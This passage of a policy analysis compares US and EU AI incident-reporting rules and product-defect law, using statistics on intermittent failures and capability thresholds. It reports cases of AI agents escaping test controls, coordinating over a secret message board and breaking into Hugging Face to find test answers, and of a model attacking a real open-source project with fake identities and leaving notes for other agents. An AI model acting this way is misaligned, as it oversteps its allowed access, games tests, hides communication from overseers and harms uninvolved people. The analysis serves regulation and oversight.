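| Event | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | FRONTIER bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
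| Loss of control of a frontier model | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the states |
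| Normal deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all four texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Even a single broken wrist would count as "bodily injury", but damage to property would not. If a developer lost control of a model that then destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the loss of control in any of the three states. The property damage would also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The developer would have to report the event only if the model had also deceived the developer.

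The injury condition is even harder to defend for stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in January and use them in June to plan an attack in which people are hurt. Under the state laws, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until June, and perhaps not even then, because it may be unable to tell that the attackers used its model. A report would be more useful in January, before anyone is hurt, because by June the authorities can no longer do much about the theft.

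The injury condition seems odd given the legislatures' explanations for these laws. SB 53 begins with a finding that prompt reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and New York's law has a similar one. A rule that requires an injury first is not much use for finding out about emerging risks. The states do get some earlier information, because large developers must regularly send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. But those summaries normally come every three months, and they contain the developer's view of what might go wrong rather than prompt reports of actual incidents.

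A narrow definition is defensible because an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one. The FRONTIER bill could well produce trivial reports. It covers any "unauthorized access" to weights, which might include an engineer briefly opening a folder without the right permission. It also makes every "loss of control" reportable without defining the phrase. The state laws don't define it either, but their injury condition excludes most doubtful cases.

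A drafter should be able to avoid both problems by requiring a report whenever someone outside the company copies a substantial part of the weights or a model gets into another organisation's computers without permission, and leaving minor internal breaches for the company's own records. This would miss some important events, but far fewer than a rule that applies only after someone is hurt.

A wider reporting duty also burdens developers much less than a ban or a licence would. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier version of SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. As with the ADA, the light burden makes a broad definition easier to defend.

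California may not revisit the point soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York has more flexibility. According to Wiley, the office that administers the RAISE Act may be able to add reporting requirements by regulation, and must include in its annual report any changes to the law it recommends.

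### The EU's definitions

The EU's AI Act also has separate terms for risks and incidents, but defines them quite differently. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

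A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and so is one breach of the right kind of obligation.

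"Directly or indirectly" concerns how many steps lie between the system and the harm, while "materially contribute" concerns how large a part the system played. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives an example of an indirect link, in which an AI system misreads a medical image and this leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The incident still counts, even though the doctor's decision comes between the system's error and the patient's injury. "Directly or indirectly" is less helpful when the system was one small influence among many. If the doctor had five reasons for the treatment and the AI's reading was the least important, it is hard to say whether the system "led to" the injury.

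The Act also allows for uncertainty about the cause. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning about the incident, and sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following its voluntary code of practice, which covers more than physical injury. The code calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone copies a model's weights or the model copies its own. Its treatment of stolen weights is therefore closer to that of the FRONTIER bill than to that of the state laws.

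### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models then communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards.

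According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a hacking test called ExploitGym, and they coordinated the attack on a secret messaging board. They apparently did not intend to do damage.

Most people would call this a serious AI incident. It also matches two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. None of the definitions requires malice, so it makes no difference that the models attacked only to pass a test. The laws also cover a developer's own "development" and "use" of a model, so they can apply even though the main model was unreleased. But the incident lacked the required scale of harm, as there is no sign that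 the breach injured anyone or came close to destroying $1 billion of property.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. The loss of control was not reportable under it because no one was injured. For the same reason, access to any weights on the compromised systems would not have been reportable either. The remaining ground for reporting is the clause on deception. The models got around OpenAI's controls and used a hidden channel, which looks like a deceptive technique. OpenAI could reply that the models merely used an unapproved way to communicate, and that hiding something from a developer is different from deceiving it.

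That clause also excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The tests were meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI might argue that testing hacking skills encourages a model to get around any controls it finds. The clause also requires the behaviour to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A successful, unplanned attack on another company is good evidence of that, but a developer could point out that nothing suggested the models were trying to kill people or destroy property. The breach was probably reportable in California, but only under the least certain clause in the definition.

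The question would be much easier to answer under the FRONTIER bill, which doesn't require an injury. Models that escape from a test and break into another company are a very clear case of "loss of control". OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, starting when it had reasonable grounds to believe it had lost control.

The bill might not have brought an earlier warning. Before the breach, OpenAI overlooked signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company traced the behaviour to May, more than two months earlier. The escapes would probably have been reportable under the bill, but the deadline depends on what the developer has learned. A company that doesn't notice an escape, or doesn't understand its importance,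 can fail to report it without breaking the rule. A broad definition of an incident is therefore much less useful without a duty to look for incidents.

In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI (2026) also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the breach as unsafe. This may help show that the released products are safer than the internal model, but it doesn't affect whether the breach was an incident, because the definitions cover what a model did and make no exception for models running with reduced safeguards.

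The EU rules might not apply, because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI used its main model only internally. If the Act did apply, the breach would fit the code of practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches more easily than the Act's list of harms, unless the breach exposed personal data.

The American and European approaches differ more sharply on personal data. Suppose an AI agent got into a government health-insurance portal and read the records of 200,000 patients, without changing or deleting anything. Under the American state laws, reading a record is neither an injury nor an obvious loss of property, so the intrusion would not be reportable unless it involved deceiving the developer. Under the FRONTIER bill, the intrusion would count only if the agent had escaped human control, which would exclude an agent that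 a hacker had told to read the records. In the EU, a breach of data protection law would probably make the event a serious incident even if the agent had read only a few records. The OECD would call it an AI incident because it violated the patients' rights.

### Many small harms and the "single incident" rule

The American definitions require the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from "a single incident", but none includes a rule for counting incidents. Suppose a model running without supervision tricks 300,000 people into sending it $5,000 each, for a total loss of $1.5 billion. The fraud exceeds the $1 billion threshold if it counts as one incident, but not if each theft counts as a separate incident.

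Insurers faced the same question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center went to court over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two. About $3.5 billion was at stake. Juries gave different answers for different insurers because the policies did not all use the same definition. This suggests that leaving "single incident" undefined in an AI law could lead to expensive disputes, though AI lawmakers have not drawn the comparison.

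The July breach could raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed other third parties' systems. A lawyer could count all the intrusions as one incident, because they came from the same failure of control, or count them separately by victim. The choice made no difference in July, since the damage seems to have been far below the limit either way.

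In the fraud example, a court might well accept that a coordinated campaign is one incident. The single-incident requirement is harder to meet when the harms have only a model in common. Suppose 20 million people a year ask a model for medical advice, and 1 in 100,000 of them dies because the advice was wrong. The resulting 200 deaths a year are about four times the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but they happen in different homes on different days, and hardly anyone would call them a single incident. The definition would also exclude them because a model giving bad advice to a willing user is not building a weapon, committing a crime or evading control.

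Lawmakers may have wanted this result. The state laws cover catastrophes, while product liability, consumer protection and medical regulation already deal with more ordinary harms. A developer that had to treat every recurring error as a potential catastrophe would produce a long safety plan in which the worst dangers were hard to find. This is a good reason to keep ordinary harms out of the definition of catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to keep them out of incident reports. The victims in the medical example may never discover that they had the same problem. The developer is more likely than anyone else to see the pattern, but the state laws don't require it to tell anyone.

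The OECD and the EU each partly cover small harms that add up. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events", but the OECD doesn't explain which events belong to the same series. The EU defines systemic risk in terms of harm that can spread at scale, which is nearly the opposite of a single-incident rule, but it sets no figure for a significant impact.

A US law could count such harms by keeping the existing thresholds but adding up harms across incidents. For example, it could require a developer to report when harms from the same model and the same kind of failure pass a set total within 12 months. In the medical example, deaths would reach a limit of 50 after about three months. The developer would have to decide which deaths had the same cause and estimate how often the failure occurs across millions of conversations, in most of which nothing goes wrong.

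## When a failure that happens only sometimes counts as a defect or an incident

Adding up similar harms works only if the developer knows how often its model fails, which is hard to measure when the failures are intermittent. Product law has dealt with intermittent failures for decades, in wheels, pacemakers and other products that usually work. A new EU directive explicitly covers software, but the other rules below come from cases and regulations that don't concern language models, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

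### Why a model fails on one run and not the next

Some failures are intermittent partly because a language model picks its words with some randomness. Suppose that at some point in an answer it has a 98% chance of picking a word that leads to safe instructions and a 2% chance of picking one that leads to dangerous ones. About 1 in 50 users who type the same question will get the dangerous answer. Developers can make the model always choose the most probable word, but some variation remains because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which word ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

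The model's answer also depends on everything else it has read, such as the deploying company's instructions, the earlier conversation and any web pages it has opened. Two users who ask the same question have often given the model quite different text beforehand.

An AI agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it will make at least one in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Anyone quoting its failure rate therefore has to say whether they mean the rate per step (0.1%) or per task (63%).

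Intermittent failures are hard to reproduce. An investigator who repeats a request 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. By the time of the investigation, the developer may also have changed the model, and the user may not have kept the conversation.

American car regulators had a similar problem when they accused General Motors of selling cars that skidded because their rear brakes locked too early. The government lost in *United States v. General Motors* (1988), where the D.C. Circuit contrasted its circumstantial evidence with two earlier cases in which the record "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms" (parts of the steering). A skid leaves no broken part to examine, and it can have other causes. Like a skid, a chatbot's bad answer leaves little to examine unless someone has saved the transcript.

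### Small rates and many uses

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 50 times a day if people use it 50 million times a day, while a model that fails once in 10 uses will fail about twice if people use it only 20 times.

Testing can easily miss rare failures. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of independent trials, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A developer that runs 1,000 trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, so it will probably hear about the problem from its users.

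The same formula shows how little a clean test can prove. The model in the running example succeeded at a dangerous task in 0 of 10 attempts with its safeguards on. For a safeguard, each such success is a failure. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence, set (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate that fits the result |
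| --- | --- |
| 10 | About 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million |

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, except in very small tests. A developer that wants to show a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure. This holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

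### How many failures make a defect

The earlier GM case over broken wheels is the most useful precedent on how many failures are enough to count as a defect. US law required car makers to warn owners about safety defects. Between 1960 and 1965, GM fitted 810,000 wheels of one type to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government would have found 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported a failure.

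Even the larger number is only about 0.19% of the wheels, or 1 in 540. Judge Harold Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, nevertheless considered it clear evidence of a "significant number of failures", by which he meant more than a trivial number. He wrote that whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. The failures normally won't be a large percentage of the parts produced.

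The two sides also disagreed about which failures count. The lower court had held that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that stayed within the weight limits in the owner's manual, though its own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Leventhal rejected both positions and counted failures in normal operation, including misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not failures from ordinary ageing and wear.

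Since the wheels were supposed to last as long as the truck, the government did not have to explain why they broke. But GM could still win by proving that owners had abused their trucks in ways it could not have foreseen. Some owners had loaded their trucks far beyond the limits, so the court sent the case back for trial.

Jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are probably the nearest AI equivalent of overloading. If thousands of people know a trick, a developer can foresee its use, so the resulting failures should count. The defence of gross abuse fits AI less well because many AI safeguards, unlike a truck wheel, are meant to stop people who are deliberately trying to cause harm. If the law excused every failure caused by a determined attacker, it would excuse the most important ones.

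GM had also sent owners letters warning them not to overload their trucks. Leventhal found the letters inadequate, partly because GM never admitted in them that the wheels were defective. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has the same weakness, since users can't learn from it which mistakes to expect.

A defect also had to create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries. In a later case, GM argued that a carburettor defect might not create such a risk. The D.C. Circuit applied the "commonsense" approach of the wheels case and ruled against GM. The carburettor could cause sudden engine fires, and no one disputed that more would occur. When a failure is this dangerous, a court can find the risk unreasonable even if the failure is rare.

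### Whether one failure makes every copy defective

A product can count as defective even if it has never failed and never will. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by a company in the Boston Scientific group. The law firm Michelmores says the manufacturer had discovered a component problem that made the devices 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail. One question, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, was whether the manufacturer had to reimburse a health insurer for the replacement of a patient's pacemaker. Courthouse News reported that the patients' original pacemakers were destroyed without being tested.

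The court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may treat all of them as defective. According to Noerr's *ECJ confirms product defects due to increased risk of failure* (2015), a patient did not have to show that their own device was faulty, and the manufacturer had to pay for any necessary replacement. If 1 in 10,000 normal devices fails and devices in the affected group fail 20 times as often, 1 in 500 of that group fails, and a court may treat the other 499 as defective too.

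The ruling's scope is unclear. The barrister Lawrence West (2015), in *Defective Products*, argued that the ruling covers only products with unusual functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. On that reading, it might cover an AI system that controls an insulin pump but not one that suggests recipes.

The court's reasoning fits AI better than pacemakers in one respect. Two pacemakers from the same series can differ physically, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its weaknesses. The filters, instructions and tools around each copy may differ, however. A failure in one company's chatbot is therefore good evidence about the underlying model but weaker evidence about another company's product that uses it.

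### Proof under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps those who cannot reproduce a failure.

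If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which for an AI system might include logs and test results. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows either of the following:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
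- An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

A further rule applies when a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The directive's preamble mentions the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

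The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. If a household robot spills boiling water on its owner, this is probably an obvious malfunction, and it shouldn't matter that the robot had carried the pan safely 5,000 times. Bad medical advice is a harder case because the user may have to prove that the advice was wrong and that a safe product would not have given it, and a court may not agree that people are entitled to expect correct answers every time.

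The directive's preamble also keeps part of the pacemaker ruling. A court may find a product such as a life-sustaining medical device defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for injury and for damage to their property or personal data, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its computers.

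### When a single malfunction is enough to report

US medical-device law requires manufacturers to report certain malfunctions regardless of how often they occur. The regulation, the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 days to report after it learns of information that reasonably suggests a malfunction. The malfunction is reportable even if no one was hurt, provided it "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if it happened again.

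If a heart monitor freezes for a minute while a nurse happens to be watching the patient, the manufacturer can't avoid reporting the malfunction just because the patient was fine. It has to consider what could happen if the monitor froze again with no nurse in the room. A similar rule for importers, also in the eCFR, covers malfunctions they discover through their own research and testing.

The ADA's rule on episodic conditions also treats the condition as active, regardless of how often it is. The device rule goes further because a court or company has to estimate what would result if the failure happened again.

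This rule is hard to apply when a failure happens often but each repeat is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and 1 in 10,000 people who receive this advice dies. If the chatbot gives the advice 50,000 times a year, about five people will die each year. A drafter who borrows the rule for AI should therefore refer to the repeats expected over a year, not to a single repeat.

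### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI gave the models internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

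In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The failure occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the failures to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs (a rate of 21%), and one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 (about 3%). The other five models had no failures in a combined 44 runs. If those runs were split evenly, each model had about nine. Zero failures in nine runs is consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the test shows much less about these five models than their clean record suggests.

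Even for Mythos 5, the true rate under these conditions could be from about 10% to 36%. That range also assumes that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents and telling them how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so a failure in one run could make failures in other runs more likely.

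It's also not obvious what to count. AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions but wrote that they were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. In a number of runs, misconfigured instructions also led agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent acted the same way despite having the instructions it needed.

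Later experiments show how much the failure rate depends on the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios and replayed the original incident with changes to the model's notes on its earlier work. Anthropic also ran replays, and Kumari reported the results in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. None of the simulated attacks could reach real targets.

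| Test of Mythos 5 | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original AISI runs | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 21% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside target | 60% |
| Anthropic's replays from one point in the incident, reported by Kumari | Starting the GitHub attack | 83% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: replays with 16 added signs that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person | Continuing the attack | 100% |
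| The same replays with an added instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack | 12% (3 of 25) |

The rows do not all measure the same behaviour, and the replays give high rates because they start when the model is close to attacking. Still, a law that set a maximum failure rate without describing the test would let a developer pick whichever row had the lowest rate.

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical barrier, such as being unable to create a GitHub account. It might therefore complete attacks more often where those barriers are lower.

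Among the other models in the simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of samples, and the other six did so in 0% to 8%. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising a test.

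If we treat Mythos 5 like GM's wheels, its 21% rate is easily significant. Anthropic could argue that the finding should be limited to the test conditions. Leventhal accepted that the same part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police and families drive so differently. Similarly, a model might be defective when it runs without filters and with full internet access, but not in ordinary use. But Anthropic would struggle to call the test conditions unforeseeable, because AISI described them as common practice in evaluations of advanced models.

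The device rule applies less clearly because it covers only death and serious injury. A successful attack on open-source software could damage many computers without injuring anyone. If the rule included serious damage to computer systems, the attempt to insert malicious code would be reportable after a single run. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident would probably not cover the attempt, because it requires actual harm.

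### Any occurrence, a rate or the effect of a repeat

The simplest rule, counting any failure as a defect, would make every probabilistic AI system defective. A model that gives billions of answers will eventually make almost every kind of mistake, so the label would no longer separate dangerous products from safe ones. Leventhal had the same worry about cars, and wrote that manufacturers did not have to make parts "that never fail", such as tyres that never wear out.

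A rule that counts any occurrence can still work for a short list of events serious enough to report the first time they happen. A good example is an AI agent attacking an organisation unrelated to its task. The objection is weak here because it is reasonable to require even a system that sometimes gets things wrong to avoid such attacks.

A rate rule avoids the objection by tolerating some failures, but the number it tolerates grows with use. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a model that just meets it fails about once a year if people use it 10,000 times a year, and about 100,000 times a year if they use it a billion times. The law could limit the expected number of failures instead, but then a model could become defective just by becoming popular. That would be a strange way to define a defect, though a high expected number of failures makes sense as a reason to require a fix.

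Leventhal's comparison with similar parts also helps answer the objection. An AI system that misreads 1 scan in 1,000 may be a good product if doctors misread 1 in 100. But the comparison should not be limited to other AI models, because a whole industry can have the same fault.

The third option is a severity rule like the one for medical devices, under which a failure counts if a repeat would be serious enough. A chatbot that gives out instructions for a working weapon could meet this test the first time, while misspelling names might not count even after millions of errors. But the rule can miss small harms that add up, such as a shopping assistant overcharging 1 customer in 200 by $3, which only a count of failures would reveal.

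The severity rule seems best for incident reports, since nobody knows the failure rate when a new problem first appears. A finding that a product is defective can lead to a recall or compensation, so it should usually reflect how often the product fails, how many people use it and how the alternatives perform. That evidence takes longer to collect. AISI declared an incident on 28 July, soon after its staff found the malicious code submission, but did not publish the failure rates from its simulated scenarios until 23 October.

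## When a capability that shows only sometimes crosses a threshold

People who test models for dangerous capabilities have to decide how many successes are enough to cross a threshold, whereas courts in product cases count failures. The invented model broke into the water utility's control system in 3 of 10 attempts with its safeguards off. A 30% success rate would be too low for a product such as a pump, but it might be enough for a criminal, especially if failed attempts had no consequences.

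### One success, any success and every success

Let *p* be the chance that a model succeeds on a single try, and suppose that the tries are independent. Researchers use three measures, which give very different impressions of the invented model:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value if *p* is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | Success on one try | *p* | 30% |
| pass@*k* | At least one success in *k* tries | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> | About 97% for ten tries |
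| pass<sup>*k*</sup> | Success on all *k* tries | *p*<sup>*k*</sup> | About 3% for three tries |

A developer could cite the 3% to call the model unreliable, and a critic could cite the 97% to call it almost certain to succeed.

Both figures also depend on *p* being exactly 30%, which ten runs can't establish. Three successes in ten runs fit any true rate from about 7% to 65% at 95% confidence. Over that range, the chance of at least one success in ten tries goes from about 50% to nearly 100%.

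Researchers usually estimate pass@*k* by running a task *n* times, with *n* larger than *k*, and counting the successes, *c*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula, 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain a success. For the invented model and two tries, it is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. For eight tries it is 100%, because only seven of the ten runs failed and any group of eight must include a success. A tester who wants to estimate the chance of a success in eight or ten tries therefore needs many more than ten runs.

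For pass<sup>*k*</sup>, *WRIT* (2026) uses the matching formula, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With this formula, the invented model's estimated chance of three successes in a row is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. Cubing the observed 30% success rate gives 2.7%, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky sample raises the cube more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

Averages over many tasks can mislead even more. Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks. It might solve the same 30% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, so extra tries wouldn't help. Or it might have a 30% chance of solving each task on any try, so it would solve nearly all of them within ten tries.

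Real models fall in between. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% at least once and 22% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58% of attempts, but second by reliability, solving 47% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. With a 58% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 0.002% of them 20 times in a row. Astra must be almost perfect at some tasks and poor at others, so its average doesn't reliably predict how it will do on any particular task. Finding out whether a model can attack a water utility requires testing it on that task repeatedly.

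### Which measure fits which threat

Pass@*k* fits threats in which attackers can easily retry and can tell when they have succeeded. Someone trying to break into a common piece of software can install a copy at home and run the model's attack code against it until something works. Failed attempts use only computing time, and nobody else sees them. For this attacker, a model with a 1% success rate is nearly as useful as one with a 50% rate, because 500 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success.

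Whether a user can check results matters as much as how easily they can retry. If a model gives ten different answers to a question about making a weapon and three are right, a novice who can't tell which three has only a 30% chance of choosing a right one. Checking the answers may take a laboratory, months of work and materials that attract attention.

When an attacker gets only one attempt, pass@1 is the right measure. Many real attacks allow more than one attempt but not an unlimited number, because each failure risks discovery. Suppose the invented model attacks a live utility, and the utility notices 1 in 5 failed attempts and locks the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%. If the utility notices half the failures, the chance falls to 46%. Good monitoring by the victim can therefore greatly reduce the danger without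 changing the model's capability.

Pass<sup>*k*</sup> suits people who depend on a model every day. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) uses it for industrial maintenance, where operators can't keep retrying until the system gets the job right. Few attackers need such consistency, but it could matter for a model that runs a long criminal operation by itself. It could also matter for a model that automates AI research, since others would have to spend time checking unreliable results.

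All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to predict pass@*k* for many tries from a small number of samples, partly by using more of the samples on the hardest problems. But it assumes a fixed chance of success on each problem, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures. A person who reads the error message and changes the request will often do better than the formula predicts. But if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing password, retrying won't help.

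### AISI's 32-step network attack

A real model has had a score similar to the invented model's. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

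AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, even though the model had not succeeded in most of its attempts. This seems right as a statement about capability, since a model is very unlikely to finish a 32-step attack by luck. However, the test network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is much weaker evidence about attacks in which someone would notice a failure.

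In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research group, says the two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion because some people judged the model by the weaker, earlier one.

The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance about 37% of the time. The results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, are better evidence. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

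Completion rates can also make a model look further from reliable success than it is. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would succeed at each step about 96% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, it would finish about 96% of its runs. The steps are surely not equally hard, but a criminal who can help the model when it occasionally gets stuck may get much better results than a test of fully autonomous attacks suggests.

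### What 50% and 80% reliability mean

Some evaluators summarise a model's performance on many tasks in one number, the time horizon. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, produces much of this work and often uses 50%. AISI's cyber estimates focus on 80%. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

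Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and it has even odds on an 8-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is then 8 hours. Its odds on a 2-hour task are 4 to 1, so its 80% time horizon is 2 hours. Its 99% time horizon is about 5 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the headline figure for a single model can depend on the reliability level.

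An attacker who can easily retry can use the model for tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. On a 32-hour task, the same model would succeed 20% of the time, and ten tries would give it an 89% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who gets only one try, even the 50% horizon overstates the model's usefulness, because the model would fail half the time on tasks of that length.

Requiring higher reliability may not delay the crossing of a threshold for long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the invented model's successors would raise their 80% horizon from 2 hours to 8 in a little over nine months, so a developer that waited for 80% reliability before adding protections would delay them by less than a year. The delay may be even shorter with the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost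 every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, so AISI could not tell where their reliability would start to drop.

### Three estimates for one model

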